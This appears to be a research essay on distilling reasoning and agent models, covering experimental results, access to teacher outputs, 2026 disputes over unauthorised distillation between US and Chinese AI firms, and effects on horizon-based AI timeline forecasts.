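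The teacher's RL seems to have been essential. In *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose Qwen3-32B as the teacher and gave it no RL on the tasks. After ordinary on-policy distillation, a 1.7B student scored 21.5% on ALFWorld, up from 7.5%. It hardly improved on WebShop and did not improve at all on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated experiments. The teacher itself scored only 50% on ALFWorld, 51% on WebShop and 12% on ScienceWorld. Although the two projects had different settings, a small teacher with the right RL was far more useful than one four times its size without it. A developer who wants good agents still has to pay for RL on the kind of task they will do, but perhaps for only one agent, which can then teach the others.

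In *Beyond Timestamps*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could avoid even that by making a model its own teacher. One copy of a 3B model received written advice about the task and scored the attempts of a second copy that had no advice. The student reached 28.1% on ALFWorld, while RL on the same model reached 75.0%. The model scored 28.9% with the advice in its prompt, so the student had roughly matched a weak teacher. On the search tasks, the student's accuracy fell from 31.7% to zero. Adding the distillation to RL raised the 3B model's ALFWorld score from 75.0% to 81.2%. A 7B model scored 80.4% there with both methods and 81.2% with RL alone, but it did better with both on the search and shopping tasks.

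RL can also add to what a student has learned from trajectories. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model and then trained it with RL, and it outperformed their best model trained in only one stage. But fine-tuning first doesn't always help. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) trained agents to navigate large codebases. Fine-tuning gave the model a better start, but the model trained with RL alone ended up performing better. The paper's explanation is that imitation made the model less likely to explore.

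In their artificial world, Men and colleagues found that on-policy distillation worked on longer tasks and with weaker starting models than RL did, as long as the teacher was nearly perfect. RL gets only one result at the end of a long plan, so it often rewards bad steps and penalises good ones, whereas a good teacher gives consistent corrections. The advantage disappeared when the teacher used recipes the student had never learned. Distillation then damaged what the student knew without fully teaching it the new recipes.

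### Training on the first tenth of an attempt

A teacher's corrections may become less useful as a student's attempt goes on. When Li, Zuo and colleagues let a teacher take over late in a student's long mathematics attempts, the teacher could hardly improve on the student. The teacher's predictions also became less certain, first at the end of attempts and later nearer the beginning, presumably because the student's text had become unlike what the teacher would write.

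Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, therefore trained two 1.5B students on only the first part of each attempt, up to a fixed share of the maximum length. In testing, the students could write full answers. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions, and the hours are for eight Nvidia H20 processors.

| Part of the maximum length used | First student | Hours | Second student | Hours |
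|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 54.8 | 29.7 | 73.0 | 39.6 |
| First 50% | 55.1 | 18.1 | 73.7 | 20.0 |
| First 25% | 55.0 | 10.2 | 73.9 | 10.4 |
| First 10% | 53.3 | 5.3 | 74.1 | 5.2 |
| Short at first, then longer | 55.1 | 10.1 | 73.5 | 10.0 |

Using half or a quarter of the length did not reduce accuracy. Using a tenth lowered the first student's score by 1.5 points but gave the second student its best result.

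The same work offers a reason why Thinking Machines Lab gained nothing by making each token answer for later ones. Suppose the teacher's score for token k contains independent noise with standard deviation δk, so the noise grows steadily along the attempt. If the student's update for token t depends on all the scores from there to the end, T, the variance of the noise is

δ² (t² + (t + 1)² + … + T²).

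The variance for the first token is about δ²T³/3, so doubling the length makes it eight times as large. If each token depends only on its own score, the variance for the first token is δ². The calculation assumes that the noise grows steadily, but it shows how unreliable late scores could spoil the training of early tokens.

Unreliable scores don't fully explain why short openings are enough. Yao and colleagues showed that a student learns mostly the same things from later tokens in a mathematics attempt as from earlier ones. A student trained on only the fourth block of 1,024 tokens scored 52.6%, not far below the 56.5% of one trained on only the first. A student checks calculations, reconsiders results and tries other approaches at many points in an attempt, so it can practise these skills in the first thousand tokens and still use them ten thousand tokens in.

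Many agent tasks don't repeat themselves in this way. Suppose a repair takes 50 turns, and in the first five the agent only lists directories and opens files. Training on the first tenth would give the agent practice at looking around a project, but none at interpreting a failed test or deciding whether its patch had broken something else.

Experiments by Zhou and colleagues give some support to this worry. One method they tested starts with short attempts and gradually lengthens them, much like the last row of the table above. On ALFWorld, it produced lower final scores than full-length training: 80.1 instead of 83.0 for the 1.7B student, and 86.5 instead of 91.8 for the 4B student. The 4B student was behind even after equal training time. On WebShop and search, however, the method matched full-length training.

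### Why the late turns get so little training

A student may learn little from the late turns even when it trains on full-length attempts. In ordinary on-policy distillation on ALFWorld, the first turn accounted for about a quarter of the loss and the first three for nearly half. The last third of the turns that Zhou and colleagues could reliably measure accounted for only 3.6% to 4.5%. Most attempts ended before reaching those turns, and the student's and teacher's predictions seemed to differ less there.

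Some of that agreement is misleading. Suppose a student has tried to open the same locked drawer five times. Given this history, even a good teacher may predict a sixth try, because repeated text is easy to continue. The student then receives almost no correction at the moment when it most needs one. Zhou and colleagues describe this with a simple model in which the earlier text forces a share λ of both models' predictions and leaves the rest free. They prove that

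measured disagreement ≤ (1 − λ) × disagreement in the free part.

If the history determines 90% of the prediction, the measured disagreement is at most a tenth of the real disagreement. This would explain an odd result on ALFWorld, where student and teacher disagreed less in failed attempts than in successful ones, especially at later turns. Failed attempts often turned into loops that both models could easily predict.

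*TurnOPD*, the method that the group developed in response, makes two changes. It ends attempts early, but normally not before the turn by which 80% of successful attempts have finished. It also gradually shifts weight from long turns to short ones. With n_t tokens in turn t and T turns in all, the weight of a turn is

(1 − α) · n_t / (n_1 + … + n_T) + α / T,

where α rises from 0 to 1 during training. A final turn with 60 of the 4,000 tokens in a 20-turn attempt would start with 1.5% of the weight and end with 5%.

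For the 1.7B student on ALFWorld, ending attempts early cut training from 4.4 hours to 2.0 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The new weights alone raised accuracy from 83.0 to 85.1. Together, the two changes raised accuracy to 86.3 and cut training to 1.9 hours. On search, however, the method scored slightly lower than ordinary distillation after the same number of steps.

Chen, Fan and colleagues looked for the turns at which a correction would change the outcome. They took 1,000 failed attempts, replaced one of the student's actions with the teacher's, and let the student continue. At turns where the two models disagreed strongly, the replacement improved the result in about 31% of cases, compared with 6% at random turns. But it made the result worse in about 19%. Even a better action can leave a weak student in a situation it can't handle.

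Their method therefore tries the teacher's action first and keeps it for training only if the student's next few turns look more like what the teacher would write. This raised the 1.7B student's average success on the three tasks from 18% to 35%. Testing actions this way requires returning the environment to an earlier state and running it again, which is easy in a simulated kitchen, often impossible on a live website, and slow when one turn involves an hour of computation.

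### The longest tasks tested

| Work | Type of task | Limit on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Fan and colleagues | Simulated household, shopping and science tasks | 15 to 30 steps |
| Men and colleagues | Artificial crafting world | 20 steps |
| Shen and colleagues | Software repair | 115 steps |
| *Terminal-Universe* | Command-line tasks | 500 turns or four hours |

Typical attempts were much shorter than the longest limits. Shen and colleagues report that their teacher rarely reached 115 steps, and the average *Terminal-Universe* trajectory would fill less than a fifth of the 256,000 tokens its agents could use. Four hours is also computer time, which is a poor guide to how long a person would need, because an agent may finish a person's day of work in an hour or spend four hours on what a person could do in ten minutes.

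None of these experiments trained a student on tasks known to take people days. The public evidence here covers much shorter work, though such studies may exist and large developers may have unpublished results. Fine-tuning on trajectories has produced capable agents for tasks with dozens or hundreds of actions, but the detailed studies of on-policy distillation for agents mostly use small models and simulated tasks that end within about 30 steps. Xiaomi's merging of specialists is an encouraging exception, in which a far larger student gained most of its teacher's lead on SWE-bench Verified.

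When tasks take days, distilling from stored trajectories means each student doesn't have to wait for its own attempts to finish, but the trajectories can't cover all the situations that the student's mistakes might create. On-policy distillation covers those situations by having each student work through long attempts of its own, which takes days again. Cutting the attempts short would save that time, but on many tasks it would also remove the difficult part.

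## Who can use reasoning traces that someone else paid for?

A company that pays for RL can always distil its own models. Other companies benefit only if they can get the traces, which was the last of the four conditions for paying once. Their access depends on how much of the teacher its developer makes available and what the developer's terms permit.

### Weights, full reasoning or answers only

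If a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with enough processors can run the model, save complete traces and compute the probability it gives to every token, including tokens that a student wrote. Those probabilities make on-policy distillation possible. Direct-OPD, which transfers only what RL changed, also needs a copy of the teacher from before its RL, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes that too.

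Some developers keep the weights private but show the model's full reasoning through a paid or free interface. Outsiders can then collect traces but usually can't use the teacher to score a student's text, which limits them to trace distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues collected their 59,000 traces for *s1* this way from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking.

Other interfaces show only the answer, perhaps with a short summary of the reasoning. Wildeford explains in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that developers summarise the reasoning to stop competitors training on it. For the counting problem, a student would get a tidy solution ending in 116, without the double count or the check that caught it. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary solutions like this teach long reasoning badly.

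A closed model's answers are still useful when its reasoning is hidden. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. A developer can also have a closed model grade a student model's attempts, which provides a reward for RL where no program can check the result. Hiding the reasoning protects agents less than mathematics models, because an agent's commands and edits have to reach the customer's computer.

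| What outsiders get | Trace distillation | On-policy distillation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | R1 |
| Full reasoning through an interface | Yes | Usually not | Gemini Flash Thinking, when *s1* used it |
| Answers or summaries | On the visible text only | No | o1 |

Price also matters, because an outsider paying list price for a large dataset would save much less than the teacher's owner. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. If Anthropic sold complete traces at that price, a dataset as large as the one used to train R1's students, 4.3 billion tokens, would cost $215,000. DeepSeek spent about $10,000 creating that dataset and $294,000 on all of R1's training after the base model. A small dataset of 1,000 traces with the same average length would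 cost under $300 at Fable's price.

### What the terms permit

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model, and DeepSeek states that users may distil R1 into other models. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to The Straits Times. However, OpenAI has also published the weights of GPT-OSS-120B, and NVIDIA used that model to write training examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

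Distillation itself is legal and common. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says that academics routinely distil commercial models, and that most people consider this legitimate if the academics are not building a competing product. Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former member of OpenAI's board. She says that breaching the terms violates a contract, and that using distillation to recreate a competitor's training data might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

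### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). In the same memo, OpenAI accepted that distillation has legitimate uses, but not for building "imitation frontier AI models", according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Google published a report the same day that, according to Just Security, documented similar attempts against Gemini.

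On 23 February, Anthropic gave more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's output. It said that the three companies mainly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use, and that DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers for RL. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba in a letter to senators, which Tom's Hardware reported, and in September it listed distillation as one of seven areas of misuse in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The September figures below come from Exame. All the figures are Anthropic's allegations.

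| Company accused | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period, or date of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | claimed in February |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | claimed in February |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | claimed in February |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12 million | 14 days in July |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. One training example can also contain many exchanges. If an agent takes 50 turns to finish a task and each turn is one exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would make 260,000 trajectories, which is still more than the 100,000 that *OpenThoughts-Agent* used to train its best model. Even if each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges counted as a full example, the total would be less than a fifth of what R1's students had. But *s1* showed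 that a thousand well-chosen traces can be enough for a large gain, so even a correct count of exchanges would be a poor measure of how much a model had improved.

Anthropic says it identified each company "with high confidence" from account data and technical evidence, but its February statement doesn't include records that would let outsiders check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. The general practice is better documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they trained Chinese models on American ones. For example, Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. Toner says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American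 models, but considers their innovation genuine.

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. DeepSeek updated both models later, which might explain the entry, though the agencies don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI made freely available.

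If R1 did learn from American models, the fixed cost in DeepSeek's accounts is too low, because it leaves out what those models cost to train. DeepSeek says in its R1 paper that it did not deliberately add OpenAI's output to the base model's pre-training data, although some web pages in that data contained it. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters about Anthropic's February claims. Moonshot later denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). OpenAI has since said that it disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

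### What governments have done

By early December 2026, the US government had mostly responded with warnings. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent a memo about foreign distillation campaigns (ASIS International). An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

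In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete. Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for industrial-scale campaigns.

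A new Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts access to computing power but not the use of model outputs. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, suppliers now need permission to sell chips to overseas data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced Nvidia chips provide.

The companies' own safeguards may already have delayed a competitor's release. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said better protection against distillation was partly responsible for delaying Z.AI's next large model, GLM-5.5. It also reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution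 told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows interim releases, which depend on post-training, while limits on computing power affect the pre-training of new flagships.

### Would anyone still pay for the teacher?

Wildeford cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024. They have to earn that back from customers, while a company that distils their models can charge less because it avoided part of the expense. If this happens often enough, the original developers have less reason to pay for the next RL run or to let outsiders use the resulting model.

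Suppose an RL run costs 100 and earns the developer an extra 20 a month until a rival offers something similar. A twelve-month lead earns 240, but a four-month lead earns only 80, so the run loses money. If the developer still earns an extra 5 a month after rivals catch up, the other eight months add 40, and the run makes a profit of 20. The argument therefore depends on how much copying shortens the lead and how much business the developer keeps afterwards. Some rivals would have caught up without copying, so only the time that copying takes off the lead should be attributed to distillation.

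A developer whose model is distilled may keep some of its business, because most distilled students are weaker than their teachers, and those that surpass them usually need RL of their own. Even Kratsios's memo says only that distilled products appear comparable on "select benchmarks". The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. But a weaker model can still take the customers who only need easy work done, and those customers may bring in much of the revenue.

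Giving a model away can also benefit the company that trained it. R1 made DeepSeek famous, and outside researchers improved its small student models with RL at their own expense, producing models such as JustRL-1.5B. NVIDIA releases open models and sells the processors people need to run them. Releasing R1 was especially easy to justify because its RL had cost so little. A company that doesn't sell chips might not release the results of an RL run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

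American developers kept offering new models through their interfaces during the alleged campaigns, and the three agencies' list of distilled models runs from GPT-3 to Claude Fable 5. The threat of copying has therefore not stopped them from releasing models, though they might have invested more without it. The clearest loss so far is that developers hide their models' reasoning, which also keeps it from researchers and paying customers. The agencies now advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect malicious distillation. Toner warns that efforts to stop distillation are likely to flag some legitimate users, and if companies follow the agencies' advice, those users could get worse answers without knowing why.

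### A lag of four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months and 7 points.

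The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same applies to Epoch's index, the real lag could be seven or eight months rather than four.

Distillation would easily explain a short lag between closed and open models, but so would other factors. Developers of open models read published research, hire experienced people and do their own RL. Chips and training methods also improve for everyone, so repeating a result costs less than getting it first. Nor does comparing open and closed models separate companies that distil from those that don't. Some open models come from American developers, and companies that keep their best models closed can distil too.

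People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The Straits Times quotes a US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary factor, and says that public information doesn't show how large its role is. A better test would be whether the lag grows once closed developers make their models harder to distil. The GLM-5.5 delay looks like early evidence that it does, but new limits on computing power arrived in the same month, so the two effects will be hard to separate from now on.

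### Who gets to pay once

A single developer can come close to paying only once for a given ability, because it has the teacher's weights and traces and permission to use both. It can spread the teacher's cost across all its models and reuse the traces in later ones.

People who use an open model as a teacher don't pay for its RL. They pay to generate traces and train students, which gets them roughly the open model's ability, some months behind the best closed models. They can keep using the weights they have downloaded, but they depend on someone else being willing to publish the next set.

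The industry as a whole pays for the same ability several times when closed developers train separately. If five of them each spend 100 units on RL for much the same skill and 100 models eventually benefit, the average share is 5 units per model plus the cost of distillation, instead of 1 unit plus distillation with a shared teacher. Publishing one of the five teachers lets the next hundred models avoid the RL expense, but it doesn't recover what the other four developers spent. Unauthorised copying lowers the industry's total spending only when the copier would otherwise have done its own RL, and the company that trained the teacher still pays for that training.

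## What does cheap distillation change in forecasts based on horizon length?

Distilling many students from one teacher lowers the average compute needed to give a model an ability, but the date of the first transformative model depends on the compute needed to train that first model. In Cotra's biological anchors report, the assumed horizon length can change that amount by a factor of ten million. If distillation shortens the horizon for the first model as well as for its students, forecasts that assume a long horizon put the date too late. If it shortens the horizon only for the students, the date stays the same and other developers catch up sooner.

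### The horizon in Cotra's formula

Cotra estimates the compute for a training run as

training FLOP = f × H × K·N^α.

Here f is the computation the model does in one subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of parameters. Training requires K·N^α samples, each H subjective seconds long.

Cotra tries the formula on a model that would learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, at least 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the model needs about 65 billion hour-long samples, and the total is

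10¹¹ × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which she priced at $200 million in 2020. With a horizon of one second, the same model would cost less than $60,000.

For a transformative model she assumes about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her central estimate for the human brain. She calls H her biggest source of uncertainty and divides the possible values into three ranges:

| Range | Horizon | Median horizon | Median training FLOP | Her probability |
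|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |

Cotra writes that the long range starts at 8.8 hours, but her median of one year implies that it starts at 1.7 weeks. The other 35% of her probability covers estimates based on the human genome, a human lifetime or all of evolution, and the chance that even the evolution estimate is too low.

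She took horizons of a year seriously because she expected a transformative model to learn new skills on the job as efficiently as a person. Evolution probably selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it might need feedback over similar periods.

The effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows. The gap between the short and long medians equals seven years of growth at tenfold a year, or nearly fifteen at threefold a year.

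Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons for the earlier dates included the possibility of training on short horizons, a lower bar for what counts as transformative, and surprisingly fast progress.

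Other corrections had nothing to do with the horizon. The discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* notes that newer research had raised α from 0.8 to 1, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much data instead of 6.3 times, which raises the estimate for very large models. In the other direction, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra had underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute. Because these other inputs also changed, fast progress since 2020 isn't enough by itself to show that her horizons were too long.

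### A fixed cost plus a cost that grows with the horizon

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested how horizon length affects the amount of data needed for training. They trained networks by RL to label handwritten digits, with a reward immediately after each label. The labels have no long-term consequences, so they could lengthen the horizon without changing the task by setting the discount factor to γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1), for horizons h from 1 to 256.

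At h = 1, the algorithm credits each label only with its own reward. At h = 256, it also credits each label with rewards for many later ones, which it did nothing to earn. This adds noise to the training updates. Hilton and colleagues derived that the variance of an update is approximately

Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2),

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π measures the noise from crediting the wrong labels. Twice the variance takes twice as many samples to average away, so the data needed should be roughly a + b·h. In the experiments, the number of labels a network needed to reach 99% accuracy did follow a line of this kind, though less closely for short horizons and larger networks.

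With invented values of a = 1,000 and b = 10, a horizon of 10 needs 1,100 samples and a horizon of 100 needs 2,000, which is less than double. Going from a horizon of 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number from 11,000 to 101,000, about nine times as many, because the fixed part, a, is by then a small share of the total. Someone who measured the number of samples needed at a short horizon and scaled it up in proportion to horizon length would therefore overestimate the number needed at a long one.

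In the experiment, a longer horizon mostly multiplied the compute needed for a given model size, without clearly changing how compute grew with size, which supports another part of Cotra's formula. The multiplier can be large. A network of the same size needed about 2,000 times as much training on the video game Dota 2 as on digits with h = 1, although the two tasks differ in more than their horizon.

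The digit task leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard, because each digit is independent of the last, the network never has to explore, and rewards are plentiful. Sparse rewards could raise the training required above a + b·h. The networks also started untrained, and Hilton and colleagues expected pre-trained models to need less experience. They weren't sure that the fixed part, a, ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks.

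*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that average reward did not extrapolate well to more compute, while a chess-style rating did. It argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. If that is right, forecasters can't assume that a formula fitted to existing tasks will hold for a transformative one.

### The first model has nobody to copy

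One view is that distillation doesn't change the date of the first transformative model at all, because no earlier model can do everything it does. Suppose its RL costs 100 units and ten distilled students then cost 10 each. The eleven models cost 200, compared with 1,100 if each had its own RL. The average falls from 100 to about 18, but nobody can train the first model until someone can afford the full 100.

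No one seems to have published this argument about horizon length in quite this form. The nearest published support is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team. It separates two kinds of progress that forecasters often combine. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the rise in the best available level that better algorithms produce for a given growth in compute. Distillation is one reason to expect faster catch-up, since a model that has reached a level can generate training data for smaller ones.

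To measure catch-up, MIRI combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, it measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used by any model to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average is a 57-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. MIRI's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An older estimate, based on pre-training from 2012 to 2023, was about threefold.

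These figures are quite uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives rates from twofold to about 30,000-fold per year for individual scores. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. He still thought threefold was too low. He expected the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year, while MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall.

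The estimates support the claim that followers spend much less than the first developer, but we can't tell from them how much of the saving comes from distillation. The post reports that Epoch AI left distilled models out of its main analysis because the compute for their final training run doesn't include the teacher's. Including them gave similar results. This is only weak evidence that distillation contributes little, because developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

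A more serious problem here is that MIRI's compute figures mostly cover pre-training. MIRI believes that, for most of the models, later training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training. The figures therefore leave out most of the RL compute that distillation is supposed to save. They also omit the teacher's compute, so a student model can make it look as if anyone could have reached the same level with equally little compute and no teacher.

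Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. It suggests that most of this progress may come from better data. Better data can mean a teacher's traces, but it can also mean a cleaner collection of web pages, which a developer can make without a stronger model to learn from.

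Advancing the frontier may take more compute than catching up to it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review, which found that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The first developer needs that compute, but followers can use the advance without repeating the research.

Confusing the two rates can shift a forecast by years. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times more compute than anyone can afford, and spending and hardware stay the same. If better algorithms cut the compute required threefold each year, the model becomes affordable in 6.3 years. Mistakenly using MIRI's catch-up rate of 20-fold a year would give 2.3 years.

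Even if distillation never lowers the first model's RL cost, it could change the forecast date indirectly. Cheap students could bring the date forward by helping researchers work faster or by earning money for the next training run. They could also delay it by taking customers from the company that would have paid for that run. None of these effects is a reason to change H in Cotra's formula.

### A chain from short tasks to long ones

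Another view is that the first model can also take less compute to train, because it doesn't have to start from scratch. Each generation learns somewhat longer tasks than the last, and distillation passes those skills to the next. Several earlier models may already be able to do parts of the job, even though none can do all of it.

Suppose that RL directly on 100-hour tasks takes 10,000 attempts, or 1,000,000 task-hours. A chain of models might instead make 10,000 attempts at 1-hour tasks, 1,000 at 10-hour tasks and 1,000 at 100-hour tasks. The total is

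10,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 120,000 task-hours,

about an eighth as much. All these numbers are assumed, and the result depends on the assumption that practice on shorter tasks cuts the number of 100-hour attempts from 10,000 to 1,000. Keeping the two shorter stages the same and changing only that number gives:

| 100-hour attempts still needed | Total task-hours | Compared with direct RL |
|---|---|---|
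| 10,000 | 1,020,000 | 2% more |
| 5,000 | 520,000 | about half |
| 1,000 | 120,000 | about an eighth |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3% |

The saving in the original example would bring the first model forward by about a year if effective compute grew tenfold a year, or by about two years if it grew threefold. Horizon length would still matter. The 100-hour attempts account for five-sixths of the task-hours, and if the next generation needed another 1,000 attempts at 1,000-hour tasks, those alone would take 1,000,000 task-hours. The total will keep rising in proportion to task length unless each longer stage needs fewer attempts.

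In 2020, Cotra modeled how the effective horizon depends on how well short skills carry over to long tasks. A share q of the training data goes to skills with a one-second horizon, a share q of the remainder goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, each stage has a fifth as much data as the one before but a horizon ten times as long, so it adds twice as much to the average horizon. The effective horizon is then about 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, each stage adds eight times as much as the last, and the effective horizon is 4.4 years. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 therefore lengthens the effective horizon about 150,000-fold.

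She also described ways to make them carry over. A developer could train a model on short steps of reasoning, link many steps together to answer a harder question, and then train the model to give the final answer directly. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had proposed a method of this kind called Iterated Distillation and Amplification, and the game-playing program AlphaZero used a similar idea. The teacher is a slow process of many short steps that can outperform any existing model, which weakens the argument that the first model has no teacher. Cotra thought such methods might reduce effective horizons to a few minutes, but more plausibly in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

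Hilton and colleagues speculate that something similar happens within a single training run, as an agent learns skills with quick feedback first and those with slower feedback later. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites their work to support adjusting the number of turns allowed per attempt to the agent's current competence, instead of always allowing the maximum.

Much of the saving in the example therefore comes from the order of the tasks and doesn't require distillation. A developer could train one model on 1-hour tasks, then 10-hour tasks, then 100-hour tasks. Distillation helps when the developer switches to a new base model partway through. If the old model has mastered 10-hour tasks, the new one can learn from it and skip the first 20,000 of its 120,000 task-hours. This saves at most a sixth of the training, because distillation also takes compute.

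Direct-OPD halved the cost of improving even the first larger model. That result and the reuse of old models' traces are some evidence for the chain, but neither shows that practice on short tasks reduces the number of attempts needed on long tasks. In Men and colleagues' crafting world, training on short tasks alone did not produce the ability to do long ones. The chain probably lowers the first model's cost somewhat, but nothing yet justifies moving Cotra's estimate from the long range to the short one.

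### Was the horizon ever the main cost?

A third view is that horizon length never mattered much, because pre-training supplies most of a model's ability and has feedback at every token. Cotra described this in 2020 as one of three ways to think about mixed horizons, and several researchers had told her it was plausible. On this view, learning to predict text gives a model concepts that it can apply to long tasks after a little further training. That training would take little compute even without distillation, so distillation could save only a small amount.

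R1 fits this view, since pre-training its base model took an estimated sixteen times as many GPU hours as its later training. The strong results from a thousand traces also fit.

However, pre-training can account for most of a model's ability while RL accounts for most of the next improvement. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, and takes this as some evidence that OpenAI expected weaker returns from more pre-training than from more RL. A forecast of the first transformative model has to include the cost of further improvements, regardless of how models gained their current abilities.

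R1's ratio of RL cost to pre-training cost also depends on the length of its attempts. Suppose they averaged 10,000 tokens, or 31 to 42 subjective minutes, and RL cost rises in proportion to length. RL would cost as much as pre-training if attempts were sixteen times as long, or 8 to 11 subjective hours, and about six times as much if they were 100 times as long. This is a rough illustration, because the effective horizon can be much shorter than an attempt and pre-training costs also rise with model size. But it shows that horizon length could have little effect on the cost of training for mathematics problems and still account for most of the cost for projects that take weeks.

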